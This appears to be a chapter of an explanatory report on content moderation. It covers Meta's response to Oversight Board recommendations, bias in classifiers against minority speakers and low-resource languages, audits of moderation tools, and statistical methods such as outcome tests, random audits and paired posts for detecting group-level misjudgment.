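An Oversight Board ruling can affect other posts in two ways. Meta has to consider whether it can apply the ruling to identical content in a similar context. The Board can also make recommendations about rules and systems, and Meta has 60 days to respond. The table shows what happened to the three recommendations from the cartoon case, according to Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*.

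| Recommendation | Meta's response | Status in June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reassess banked content that often wins on appeal | Implementing in part | Complete |
| Limit the time between flagging a bank entry for review and removing it if harmless | Implementing in part | In progress |
| Publish error rates for banks under each rule | No further action | No further updates |

"Complete" can mean that Meta has finished only the part it agreed to do. In its first recommendation, the Board asked Meta to tell it which appeal rates trigger a review and to confirm publicly that all banks of violating content had such a mechanism. Meta promised a gradual approach that would vary between banks. It rejected the third recommendation because figures for individual banks might confuse people without more context. That is a weak reason, since Meta could publish the context too.

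The Board says Meta responded to the case by setting up a team to manage the banks better and introducing "spike" detection to find harmless content that its software is removing in large numbers. The same problem can occur in other systems. In 2025 the Board asked for similar detection for the symbols of dangerous organisations, which Meta also bans using a list. In June 2026, Meta was still assessing whether this was feasible.

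Across all the recommendations, the implementation record depends heavily on who counts and what they count.

| Source | What it counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Recommendations it had committed to implement or explore by the end of 2025 | 80% of 326 |
| Oversight Board | Recommendations Meta had implemented, in the five-year report | 75% of more than 300 |
| Oversight Board, December 2023 | Recommendations with published evidence of full or partial implementation | 27% of 242 |

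*Burden of Proof*, by Shiffman, Miller and colleagues, gives the 27% figure and describes how the Board checks Meta's claims. For another 19% of recommendations, Meta said it had done the work but published no proof, and for 33% it reported progress. Together, the three groups make up 79%, so the Board's more recent figure of 75% probably includes a lot of work that is unfinished or that outsiders can't verify. The stricter count has been rising. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 60 recommendations with evidence of full implementation and 47 with evidence of partial implementation, 32 more in total than a year earlier.

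Changes to enforcement systems are the hardest to verify because, unlike changes to public rules, they are visible only to Meta. Outsiders cannot check whether a bank has a circuit breaker, for example. Enforcement recommendations made up 29% of the recommendations with evidence of implementation and 47% of those in progress.

Public data can sometimes help show whether a platform has carried out a decision. The Board told Meta to allow the Iranian protest slogan "marg bar Khamenei", which literally means "death to Khamenei" but which protesters use to mean "down with Khamenei". Meta said it had complied but gave no evidence. The Board used a tool for searching public posts and found almost 30% more posts with the slogan on Instagram after its decision, but no statistically significant change in Facebook groups and pages. The five-year report mentions only the Instagram result.

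Even a recommendation that Meta has accepted may not solve the problem. After the Oversight Board asked for a framework to evaluate Meta's work on elections, Meta confirmed in June 2025 that it had one. In October 2026, the Board complained that Meta still had no public measures of how well its enforcement worked during elections (Oversight Board, 2026). Meta had just wrongly acted against the Instagram account of the US protest movement No Kings and the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. The Board thought that Meta's existing safeguards should have caught the first mistake and that Meta should have sent the second case to its expert reviewers.

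European out-of-court dispute bodies have less power than the Board, because their decisions don't bind the platform even on the post in dispute. Platforms often leave these decisions unanswered, so a user can win and still not get her post back. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the share of disputes where they carried out the decision, but that figure doesn't show whether they also corrected a bank or a label.

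A platform that disagrees with a dispute body's decisions could still learn from them. Each platform decision that Appeals Centre Europe overturned after seeing the content could become a regression test. Its default decisions are not useful for this because it makes them without seeing the content.

### The risk of learning only from appeals

A platform that corrects its systems only after appeals adapts them to the users who appeal. Suppose it wrongly removes 100 posts by professional photographers and 100 by teenagers. The photographers need their accounts for work, so 40 of them appeal, but only five of the teenagers do. Even if all the appeals succeed, the platform corrects 40 labels for photographers and five for teenagers. The other 155 posts, 95 of them by teenagers, stay in the training data labeled as violations. The next classifier will probably make fewer mistakes about photographers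 than about teenagers, although the old one treated both groups equally badly.

Failed appeals can also reinforce a system's mistakes. The Colombian user lost the appeal to Meta, so a classifier trained on appeal outcomes would have received a second label marking the cartoon as a violation.

Learning from authors' successful appeals also biases the system towards leniency, because each correction favours leaving content up. Unless the platform also learns from appeals by people who reported content, its software may remove less and less, even under rules where missed violations are the bigger problem.

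The alarm rule has the same weakness as the training data. If one removal in ten leads to an appeal, it takes about 50 removals to produce five appeals, but if only one in 100 does, it takes about 500. An entry that affects only people who never appeal will never trigger the alarm.

The best remedy is to add randomly chosen cases to the training data. If reviewers rechecked a random half of the removals in each group, they would find about 50 mistakes about photographers and 50 about teenagers. The platform could still use appeals to find urgent mistakes and learn why users object, but it should use the random sample to decide how heavily to weight each kind of mistake in training. It should also regularly check a few bank entries that remove a lot of content and attract no appeals.

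## How enforcement fails minority communities

The platform in the last example misjudged photographers and teenagers equally often but corrected its mistakes unequally. For many minority communities, the initial decisions are also worse, because platforms wrongly remove their members' posts and leave up abuse aimed at them.

Software that reacts to single words can easily remove a minority group's harmless posts while leaving up attacks on the group. Suppose members of a group write 1,000 harmless posts containing a slur they have reclaimed, and outsiders write 1,000 attacks on the group, of which only 200 contain the slur. Software that removes every post with the slur takes down all the harmless posts and leaves up 800 attacks. If the platform takes the slur off its list of banned words, the harmless posts return, but so do the other 200 attacks. Adding more words to the list catches some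 of the 800 but removes more harmless posts.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) argue in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that wrongful flagging and missed abuse both come from judging a message by its vocabulary instead of by what it does. They acknowledge that most research on wrongful flagging concerns dialects of English, while most research on missed abuse concerns languages with little training data. The claim that both failures affect the same people is therefore partly an inference.

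### African American English and the people who label it

The best-documented case is African American English, a dialect many Black Americans speak. For *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of tweets that people had labelled for hate speech or abuse. With every dataset, the classifiers flagged tweets in African American English at substantially higher rates than tweets in standard American English. Sap and colleagues (2019) found that tweets in the dialect were up to twice as likely to be labelled "offensive".

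The raters were part of the problem. They were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them which dialect it was probably in. A later study by some of the same researchers, also summarised by Sabadin and colleagues, found that raters with more racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to object to African American English. A classifier trained on those raters' labels could learn to flag Black users for their dialect and miss attacks on them.

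In *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, Haimson and colleagues (2021) surveyed users about their removals. Black, transgender and politically conservative participants reported losing posts and accounts more often than others, but the kinds of posts removed differed. Conservatives' posts had often broken rules, such as those against misinformation or hate speech. Black participants often lost posts about racism, and transgender participants lost posts that platforms had classed as adult content, though many of these posts followed the rules or fell into a grey area. The survey relied on users' accounts of their own posts, so it can't establish how often the platforms were wrong.

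More recent studies suggest that the dialect problem has persisted. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, which on average scored African American English as 1.8 times more toxic than standard English. For "identity hate" the ratio was 8.8. This is one fairly old model, though, and platforms are moving to language models. Developers often train those with reward models, which score possible answers so that the language model learns to produce the ones people prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on African American texts and often scored those texts lower than mainstream equivalents. The study didn't test moderation, but it identifies a way the old bias could enter the new systems.

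### Commercial services and Twitch

Many websites send comments to a moderation service run by a large technology company and get back scores for categories such as hate or insults. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five such services with more than five million queries. The table gives its results on two English datasets. HateXplain consists of short posts with mostly open abuse, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on stereotypes and veiled hostility. "Wrongly flagged" is the share of harmless posts that the service called hateful, and "missed" is the share of hateful posts that it called harmless.

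| Service | HateXplain: wrongly flagged | HateXplain: missed | SBIC: wrongly flagged | SBIC: missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Comprehend | 44% | 20% | 13% | 25% |
| Google Natural Language | 77% | 4% | 50% | 22% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 61% | 10% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 41% | 9% | 9% | 53% |
| Perspective (Google) | 42% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

Google's service had the fewest misses on both datasets because it flagged so much. On a third dataset, it flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although only 200 of the 400 were hateful.

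To find out why, the researchers took sentences that mentioned a majority group and changed only the word for that group to one for a minority. Words for gay people raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training data may explain this. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences that contained neutral words for minorities were labeled "hate speech", so a model trained on similar data would learn to treat the word "gay" as a sign of hate speech. Words for Latino and Asian people had little of this effect and sometimes lowered the score. The services also tended to miss more of the hate against these two groups.

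The harmless posts in such datasets are unusually difficult to classify, so these error rates don't describe an ordinary website. The labels are also disputable. Two of the researchers reread a sample of the posts counted as wrongly flagged and judged that between 2% and 13% of them, depending on the service, were hateful. The tests date from 2024, and the companies may have changed their services since.

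An audit of Twitch, a live-streaming site, tested the influence of single words more directly. Streamers can turn on AutoMod, a tool that blocks chat messages. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent it more than 107,000 comments from four datasets in private streams. With the hate filters at their strictest, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages overall, but only about 7% on two datasets of implicit hate.

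The researchers then took 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had let through and replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur. AutoMod blocked all of them. Next, they had GPT-4o write inoffensive sentences, some educational and some affirming, using 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs. Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words in an empowering context, but AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest.

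The tool would surely block a much smaller share of everyday chat about minorities, because a model wrote the harmless sentences and the researchers chose the 20 phrases for their sensitivity. The audit also covered only English text. But the slur experiment is strong evidence about the cause, because it changed the wording while keeping the hostility.

### Reclaimed slurs and the unknown speaker

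A model that reads a whole sentence should do better than a word list. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested this on 300 English social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs, one against Black people, one against gay men and one against women. At least five members of the relevant community had rated each post. The audit covered four general language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), with Perspective as an older baseline.

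The systems agreed poorly with the raters' majority judgment. Chance and Chang measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Across the three slurs, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. For the slur against Black people, only Llama 3 scored above zero, at 0.04. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only with a prompt that defined reclaimed and derogatory use. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post.

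Definitions in the prompt made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. ShieldGemma improved the most after the researchers added a sentence to its policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. On average, this lowered its estimated probability of a violation by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that the model simply became more lenient. The larger drop for reclaimed posts might mean that it could also distinguish the two slightly, but the change still made it more likely to miss real attacks.

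The comparison is somewhat unfair to the systems. The raters were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, while the basic prompt didn't mention this. WildGuard's developers built it to detect harmful requests to chatbots, which is a different task. None of the language models is current, and newer ones may do much better.

The raters also disagreed with each other. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), 21 people from the three communities labelled the posts. On a similar scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance, their agreement was 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.15 for the one against gay men and only 0.06 for the one against Black people. Interviews suggested that personal history accounted for some of the differences. The study recruited raters through professional networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers, so they don't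 represent their wider communities. But if members agree this little, one insider on a rating team can't speak for the rest of their community.

The raters also said whether they would report each post if its author belonged to the group and if the author didn't. For two of the three slurs, Perspective's scores were closer to the answers about an outsider. A system that receives only the text can't distinguish the woman with the Pride photo from a stranger insulting her with the same words, and Perspective mostly scored such posts as if an outsider had written them.

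Training data may also matter. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2021 test in which four systems classified harmless swearing almost perfectly but got only 18% to 40% of harmless reclaimed slurs right. They attribute this to training data that contained plenty of friendly swearing but few slurs used in solidarity.

### Hate that platforms leave up

User reports should catch some of the abuse that software misses. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed 1,433 platform decisions to leave up content that users had reported as hate speech, and overturned 1,006 (70%). The overturn rate was 83% for TikTok, 74% for Instagram, 61% for Facebook and 58% for YouTube.

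The Centre overturned platforms' decisions in 84% of disputes from digiQ, a Slovak digital-safety group. Most of these disputes concerned Slovak-language posts attacking Roma, LGBTQI+ people, migrants, Muslims and Jews. Vigilia Tech, another organisation, submitted hundreds of disputes about racist content on Instagram during or after a Champions League match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026. Many concerned comments comparing Black footballers to monkeys, which Meta's rules explicitly forbid. The Centre had reviewed 20 of these disputes by the time it published its figures, and it overturned Meta's decision in all of them.

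Campaign groups chose many of these disputes, so the rates do not describe all reports of hate speech. Three groups, including digiQ, had a 68% success rate, which raised the Centre's overall figure. Their disputes don't explain the 70% rate for hate speech, because if nearly all of them concerned hate speech, the rate for everyone else's hate speech disputes was about 75%. But other campaigners and individual users may also have picked their clearest cases.

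Even so, somebody had reported these posts and the platform had decided to keep them. In the cases from the three groups, the Centre knows of only a handful of decisions that platforms have carried out.

The Centre also overturned 35 of the 77 hate-speech removals it reviewed, or 45%. Platforms evidently both leave up posts that break the hate-speech rule and remove posts that don't. The Centre doesn't publish who wrote the removed posts, so its figures can't show whether the groups that suffer the abuse also have their own posts wrongly removed.

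The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) explains how two uses of the monkey emoji to target Black people stayed up after several checks. A Facebook user in Brazil posted a film clip of two men arguing over who owns a monkey, with a monkey emoji as the caption. Text on the video labeled the men "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid" and mentioned boys rising to prominence in Brazilian football. On Instagram, a user in Ireland condemned teenagers who had shouted a racist slur at a Black woman. Someone replied that they looked forward to "glorious fun" in the street with "all the" monkeys, using the emoji in place of the word "monkeys".

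Meta's software flagged both posts as possible violations. It then classified the Brazilian post as harmless, and it took no action on the Irish comment because it couldn't confidently identify the language as English. Twelve people reported the Brazilian post and 62 reported the Irish comment, but Meta didn't prioritise either for human review. A routing fault also sent the Brazilian post to a reviewer who didn't know Portuguese. When users appealed, human reviewers left both posts up. Meta removed them only after the Board selected the cases. In February 2026 the Board ruled that both broke the rule against dehumanising comparisons.

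The Oversight Board's *Hateful memes video montage* (2024) had already listed earlier cases in which Meta missed hate speech against Black, Jewish and transgender people.

Some of Meta's choices make such misses more likely. Since January 2025 it has generally removed hateful posts only after a report from a user or partner organisation, except in crises and for some specific risks. Its classifiers prioritise explicit violations, which favours people who use coded language. When the Board asked about language models, Meta said it used them mainly to recheck posts already flagged for removal. This can prevent the removal of harmless posts, but it can't catch attacks that the first system missed.

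The Board also searched for popular public posts with the monkey emoji. Most were about actual monkeys, pranks or memes. In discussions about Black people, some people used it as an insult, others used it to condemn racism, and some who appeared to be Black used it about themselves or as a joke. A ban on the emoji would therefore remove posts by this last group along with the insults.

In *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025, last updated April 2026), Meta accepts the Board's recommendations to audit the classifiers' training data and to monitor emojis around major sporting events. Meta says it will also train the classifiers on samples of content that its newer AI has acted on. If the newer AI misreads a community, the classifiers could learn the same mistake.

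### Languages with little data

In many languages, software has too few examples to recognise either abuse or ordinary speech. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages, ranging from a keyword list to two recent multilingual models built for moderation. Native speakers wrote the hateful and harmless test cases to resemble each other. The researchers measured how often each system ranked a randomly chosen hateful case above a harmless one in each language, and compared this with the accuracy of an individual native speaker.

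The systems fell short of the native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages grew as the systems improved. Arabic has hundreds of millions of speakers, so having many speakers does not guarantee a language good moderation. In one language, the same system flagged more harmless posts and missed more hateful ones than any other, so the two failures can occur together.

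A platform that counts only wrongful removals can easily overlook abuse that it fails to remove in some languages. If its software can't process a language and flags nothing written in it, the platform will have no wrongful removals in that language. It will appear to treat the speakers perfectly, even though it leaves up all the abuse.

The usual shortcut is to machine-translate English training data, which gives a model many more examples but few of the insults, jokes and code words that people invented in the other language. In AfriHate, a project that Sabadin and colleagues describe, native speakers who knew the local culture instead labeled posts in 15 African languages. Models' results still varied greatly by language. The project's researchers also noted cases in the Global South where platforms did not moderate at all, and others where platforms removed posts because they contained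 certain keywords, regardless of context.

A 2018 human-rights assessment that Facebook commissioned concluded that the company had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. In 2023, Amnesty International reported that Meta's systems had failed to deal properly with content targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia, and that its algorithms had amplified that content.

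Human reviewers can also misapply a rule's exceptions when they can't easily read the guidance. In a case about LGBTQIA+ Arabic speakers, the Oversight Board found that Meta was wrong to remove a post and warned against silencing people who already face censorship. The Board recommended translating Meta's internal guidance into Modern Standard Arabic so that moderators could better judge when to allow a slur.

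### False reports

Hostile users can get a minority group's posts removed by coordinating their reports, even if the reviewer is unbiased. Suppose two groups each write 1,000 harmless posts. Hostile users report 400 of the first group's posts, while only 20 of the second group's posts are reported. A reviewer who wrongly removes 5% of the harmless posts they see will take down 20 posts from the first group and one from the second. The error rate per review is the same for both groups, so a check of the reviewer's accuracy will not reveal the problem.

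Repeated reports make wrongful removal more likely if each one triggers a new review. A harmless post with a 5% chance of removal in each review has a 40% chance of being removed within ten independent reviews. The platform can prevent this by treating the reports as one case and requiring new evidence before it reopens the case.

Outsiders rarely see who reported a post, so there is little public evidence of how often false reports target minorities. In 2021, however, Meta said it had removed a network in Vietnam that filed false reports against activists and other critics of the government. Meta now relies more on user reports, which gives such networks more influence over what its reviewers see and leaves a community less protected if its members have given up on reporting.

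### The dispute over remedies

CyberWell (2026) proposes stricter enforcement and wants Meta to apply the emoji ruling to attacks on other minorities. The group has found people using pig, rat and monkey emojis to refer to Jews, and a juice box emoji because "juice" sounds like "Jews". If platforms remove only open abuse, anyone who learns the code can continue the abuse, and the targets have to put up with it or leave.

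Most people who post a juice box emoji are talking about juice, and stricter settings do little good when the software can't recognise the context. On Twitch, raising AutoMod above its lowest active setting improved its performance by only 1.1%. At the middle setting, few of the harmless test sentences still got through, and the strictest setting blocked most of those. Extra checks on monkey emojis under Black players' posts on match nights are easier to defend because they are narrow.

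Others want looser rules or less enforcement. This would restore many posts that use reclaimed slurs or discuss racism, without the platform having to find out who wrote them. It would also make false reports less effective, because fewer reported posts would break a rule. Meta cut back its automated enforcement in 2025, saying it made too many mistakes.

But looser rules also benefit attackers, and relying on reports leaves more of the work to their targets. In the emoji cases, even 74 reports weren't enough. The 2021 survey shows why this dispute is partly about values. Looser rules would restore posts by Black and transgender users that never broke the rules, but also posts by conservatives that did. People who think those rules were too strict will see restoring the conservatives' posts as a benefit, and fewer errors won't change their minds.

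Speaker-sensitive rules would let members of the targeted group use a slur and forbid everyone else from using it. This is close to how many people judge slurs in conversation, and it addresses a cause of enforcement failures that no word list can. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which information about the sender and the situation improved moderation.

Finding out who belongs to a group is difficult. Few users would want a platform to keep a record of their race or sexuality, and in some countries such a record could endanger them. Guessing membership works badly for small groups. If 5% of users belong to a group and software classifies 90% of members and 90% of others correctly, about two-thirds of the people it treats as members will be outsiders. Users could declare their own membership, but a racist could falsely claim to be a member. A blanket permission for members would also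 allow them to abuse each other.

A platform can avoid much of this by looking at how the slur is used instead of who the author is. Chance and colleagues found that raters' willingness to report a post depended partly on whether the slur was derogatory and whether the author aimed it at themselves. If someone calls herself and her friends by a slur in a caption, the wording is useful evidence of how she means it, even if the platform has no record of her sexuality. If the meaning is still unclear from the text, the platform can send the post to a reviewer who knows the community, and let the author explain on appeal.

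The last proposal is to give communities control over the rules, because they know their own language and can notice when a word changes meaning. Chance and Chang suggest that communities help write the policy, that humans review cases where the meaning depends on the speaker, and that platforms audit a system for such failures before using it. Local control also suits a network of forums, where a queer group can allow a word that a general news forum bans.

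But members of a community disagree with each other, as the raters' low agreement on slurs shows, so a few representatives could easily impose their own taste on everyone else. Controlling a forum also doesn't help a footballer whose attackers comment on his public posts. And a forum full of racists would have the same right to set its own rules, so site-wide rules like Reddit's are still necessary.

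Twitch gives communities a small amount of control by letting streamers allow particular words in their own chat. A Black streamer could permit a reclaimed slur so that regular viewers can use it, but Shukla and colleagues point out that this may also let hostile visitors use it. To stop them, the streamer needs moderators who can tell the two uses apart, or much better software than AutoMod.

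## Testing for systematic misjudgment of a group

Researchers sent AutoMod test messages and found from what it blocked that it reacts to single words. It is harder to find out whether a system misjudges a group in everyday use, because researchers have to compare its mistakes about that group with its mistakes about everyone else, and the result depends on which mistakes they count.

### Five measures that can disagree

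An auditor can calculate precision, calibration and the reversal rate separately for each group, along with the wrongful-removal rate (the share of acceptable posts that the system removes) and the missed-violation rate (the share of rule-breaking posts that it leaves up).

Suppose football fans and gardeners each write 10,000 posts, and 10% of the fans' posts break a rule, compared with 2% of the gardeners'. The software removes 2% of the acceptable posts and 80% of the violations in both groups. Users appeal 20% of the wrongful removals and 3% of the correct ones, and a reviewer who makes no mistakes decides each appeal.

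| | Football fans | Gardeners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts that break a rule | 1,000 | 200 |
| Violations removed | 800 | 160 |
| Acceptable posts removed | 180 | 196 |
| Wrongful-removal rate | 2% | 2% |
| Missed-violation rate | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | 82% | 45% |
| Reversal rate | 60% | 89% |

A harmless post has the same chance of removal in both groups. The gardeners commit fewer violations, so mistakes make up a larger share of their removals. Someone who saw only the precision or the reversal rate would conclude that the platform mistreats gardeners.

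Calibration can differ between groups for the same reason. If every removed post had a score of 0.82, the score would be right for the fans and much too high for the gardeners.

Better engineering can reduce this conflict, but only a system that makes no mistakes escapes it entirely. Let v be the share of a group's posts that break a rule, m the missed-violation rate and P the precision. The wrongful-removal rate f is then

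f = v / (1 − v) × (1 − P) / P × (1 − m)

If two groups violate the rules at different rates, software that has the same precision for both and catches the same share of each group's violations must remove different shares of their acceptable posts. To reach 82% precision for the gardeners while still catching 80% of their violations, the software could remove only 0.37% of their acceptable posts. A fan's acceptable post would then be more than five times as likely to be removed as a gardener's.

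To assess how moderation treats people who follow the rules, it is best to start with the wrongful-removal rate, which measures their risk of losing a post. For missed violations, the relevant group is usually the people a post attacks, whoever wrote it. An audit of racist abuse should therefore group missed violations by target and wrongful removals by author.

### What appeals hide

Suppose two groups write the same number of posts. The platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts from Group A, whose members appeal 20% of those removals. It wrongly removes 2,000 from Group B, whose members appeal only 5%. Even if reviewers decide every appeal correctly, they will find 200 errors against A and 100 against B. The appeal records will therefore show half as many errors against B as against A, although the platform made twice as many.

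Comparing reversal rates instead of counts helps only sometimes. Suppose the platform removed 5,000 posts from each group, and 3% of A's rule-breakers appeal. A's reversal rate is then 62.5%. If B's rule-breakers are also only a quarter as likely to appeal as A's, B's reversal rate is 82%, which correctly suggests that B is treated worse. But if B's rule-breakers appeal as often as A's, B's rate is 53%, and B again appears to be treated better.

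*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by three Meta employees, proposes using these counts only as a minimum number of mistakes, which is valid no matter how unrepresentative the people who appeal are. If a platform promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, and users successfully appeal 4.7% of them, it has broken its promise, even if a third of those reversals were themselves mistakes.

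Comparing two groups' minimum error rates can't show which group is misjudged more often, though. With 5,000 removals each, A's successful appeals come to 4% of removals and B's to 2%. Only A exceeds the 3% limit, even though B's removals were wrong twice as often (40%, compared with 20% for A). Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives less protection to groups that appeal less, and warn against using it to test for discrimination.

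Groups may appeal less because appealing is harder for them. *AppealMod* (2023) describes a system that asks banned Reddit users to fill in a questionnaire before moderators consider their appeal. The researchers caution that people whose first language isn't English may have been more likely to give up, though they didn't test this. Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes about content in most languages spoken in the EU, but users must fill in its forms in one of seven languages. Even so, Lithuania, Cyprus and Slovakia, whose main languages aren't among the seven, were among the five countries with the most eligible disputes per person. Active campaign groups may explain part of this, as in Slovakia, so an auditor can't assume that a language barrier lowers the number of disputes.

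### The outcome test

The economist Gary Becker proposed testing for discrimination by looking at the results of decisions, a method called the outcome test. If Black borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the bank may be lending only to exceptionally reliable Black applicants. A platform can apply the same test to moderation by comparing precision, the share of removals that were correct, across groups. If removals of one group's posts turn out to be wrong more often, the platform may be removing that group's posts on weaker evidence.

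The outcome test has a well-known flaw called inframarginality. It compares averages, but a double standard concerns the cases that only just meet the threshold. A platform might remove any post with at least an 80% probability of breaking a rule. If 50 of 100 removed posts by fans have a 99% probability and the other 50 have an 81% probability, the average precision is 90%. If 10 of 100 removed posts by gardeners are at 99% and the other 90 are at 81%, it is 83%. The test then suggests that the platform is harsher on gardeners, even though the threshold is the same for everyone.

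In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) studied 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that the flaw can make the outcome test misleading in practice. They developed a method that estimates each group's threshold and distribution of risk together. But Gaebler and Goel (2024) note in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* that the method's estimates are sensitive to the exact form of the model.

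Their own, simpler solution combines the outcome test with a comparison of how often each group faces the decision. In moderation, it would find a double standard only if a group had both a higher removal rate and lower precision. In the table, the software removed 9.8% of the fans' posts and 3.6% of the gardeners'. The gardeners have lower precision but also a lower removal rate, so the test correctly finds no double standard.

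Gaebler and Goel proved that when the two comparisons agree, the conclusion is correct under one main assumption. The assumption is that the share of posts from one of the groups steadily rises or steadily falls as the probability of a violation rises. They found that this roughly held in data on lending, law students, bail and policing. They then applied the test to 2.8 million police stops in California and found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

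The assumption may fail more often in moderation, because it tends to fail when one group is harder to judge than the other, and software trained on little text in a dialect has trouble judging posts written in it. The test also checks only whether the threshold is the same for both groups. A platform can apply one threshold to everybody and still remove far more harmless posts by dialect speakers because its software judges their posts less accurately. Most of these speakers will care more about losing their posts than about the threshold, so an audit should measure the error rates directly.

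### Random audits

A good audit of wrongful removals works like this:

1. The auditor chooses the groups, the period and the comparisons before seeing any results.
2. Software draws random posts from each group, including posts it removed and posts it left up.
3. People who know the community judge each post against the rule, with the surrounding discussion but without the software's decision.
4. Several people judge each post independently, and the auditor records their disagreements.
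5. The auditor calculates the share of acceptable posts that the software removed in each group, with a range of uncertainty.

The number of posts needed depends mostly on the size of the difference the auditor wants to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the two wrongful-removal rates, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

acceptable posts. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no difference. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting a real difference of that size. Telling 2% from 4% takes about 1,140 acceptable posts per group. Telling 2% from 3% takes about 3,820, while 2% from 6% takes only about 370.

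The auditor can review fewer posts if the platform knows how many posts each group wrote. A random sample of 1,140 acceptable posts with a 2% error rate contains only about 23 wrongful removals, while a sample of 200 of the fans' removals contains about 37. From those 37, the auditor can estimate that 18.5% of all 980 removals, or about 181, were wrong. Dividing 181 by the number of acceptable posts the fans wrote gives their error rate. Since most posts are acceptable, dividing by all the fans' posts gives nearly the same answer.

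Missed violations take more labeling to find. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) calculate that if one visible post in 1,000 breaks a rule, estimating that rate to within 20% takes about 96,000 randomly chosen posts. They recommend stratified sampling, in which a classifier sorts the visible posts into bands by score and people label a random sample from each band. Suppose people find 40 violations in a sample of 100 from a band of 5,000 high-scoring posts, and one in a sample of 200 from a band of 95,000 low-scoring posts. The estimate is 2,000 plus 475 violations, or about 2.5% of all visible posts.

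A biased classifier makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because people make the final judgments. For example, if the classifier gives low scores to coded attacks on a minority, those attacks end up in the huge low-scoring band, and the auditor needs more labels there.

Wei and colleagues tried the method on personal attacks in six subreddits and estimated that it would reduce labelling by 15% to 42%. They estimated that r/politics had removed at most 10% of its personal attacks and r/legaladvice at most 84%. These are upper limits because the researchers couldn't see the removed comments and assumed they were all personal attacks. A platform has its own removal records, so it could make much better estimates.

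### Paired posts

An audit can find that a system removes more of one group's harmless posts without showing why. Testers can isolate one possible cause by comparing the system's decisions on two versions of a post that differ only in an identity term, as Hartmann and colleagues did, or only in dialect.

Pairs in which both versions get the same decision provide little evidence about bias. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pairs, the software removes only the minority version in 32 and only the majority version in eight. If the identity term made no difference, these 40 pairs should split about evenly, and a split this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in 5,000 tests. Forty pairs are enough for a clear result because the two versions of each post are compared directly with each other.

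Pairs can also correct a misleading average. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) found that the model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people in a test set, compared with at most 3.6% for other groups. But eight of its 13 mistakes involved reclaimed slurs, which the test set included for only some groups. When the researchers held the wording constant, the differences in wrongful flags mostly shrank towards zero. The differences in missed hate speech remained, so the target's identity itself seems to matter there.

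Similar results on paired sentences don't show that the system treats Black users fairly. If only some groups use reclaimed slurs, a system that can't understand them harms only those groups. Pairs can't measure this harm because a sentence with a reclaimed slur has no natural equivalent for the majority. They also miss differences in what each group usually writes about, so they should supplement an audit of real posts.

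Pairs need to be written carefully. "Proud to be gay" and "proud to be straight" differ in more than the group they name, because the second is sometimes used as a taunt. Native speakers should write the dialect versions, because software may produce spellings that nobody uses.

### HateCheck and its successors

A functional test checks one ability at a time. The best-known set of these tests for hate speech is HateCheck, by Röttger and colleagues. It includes insults, threats, negated statements, reclaimed slurs and counter-speech (posts that quote or mention hate to condemn it). According to *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (2024), HateCheck covers seven target groups. A later version, GPT-HateCheck, covers the same groups but leaves out the five tests on spelling variations.

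Results for each kind of example can be much more useful than one overall score. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) gave three language models several definitions of hate speech and averaged their errors separately for each kind of HateCheck example.

| Kind of example | Llama 3 | Mistral | Flan-T5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quotes hate speech to condemn it | 94% wrong | 77% wrong | 85% wrong |
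| Mentions hate speech to condemn it | 80% wrong | 42% wrong | 69% wrong |
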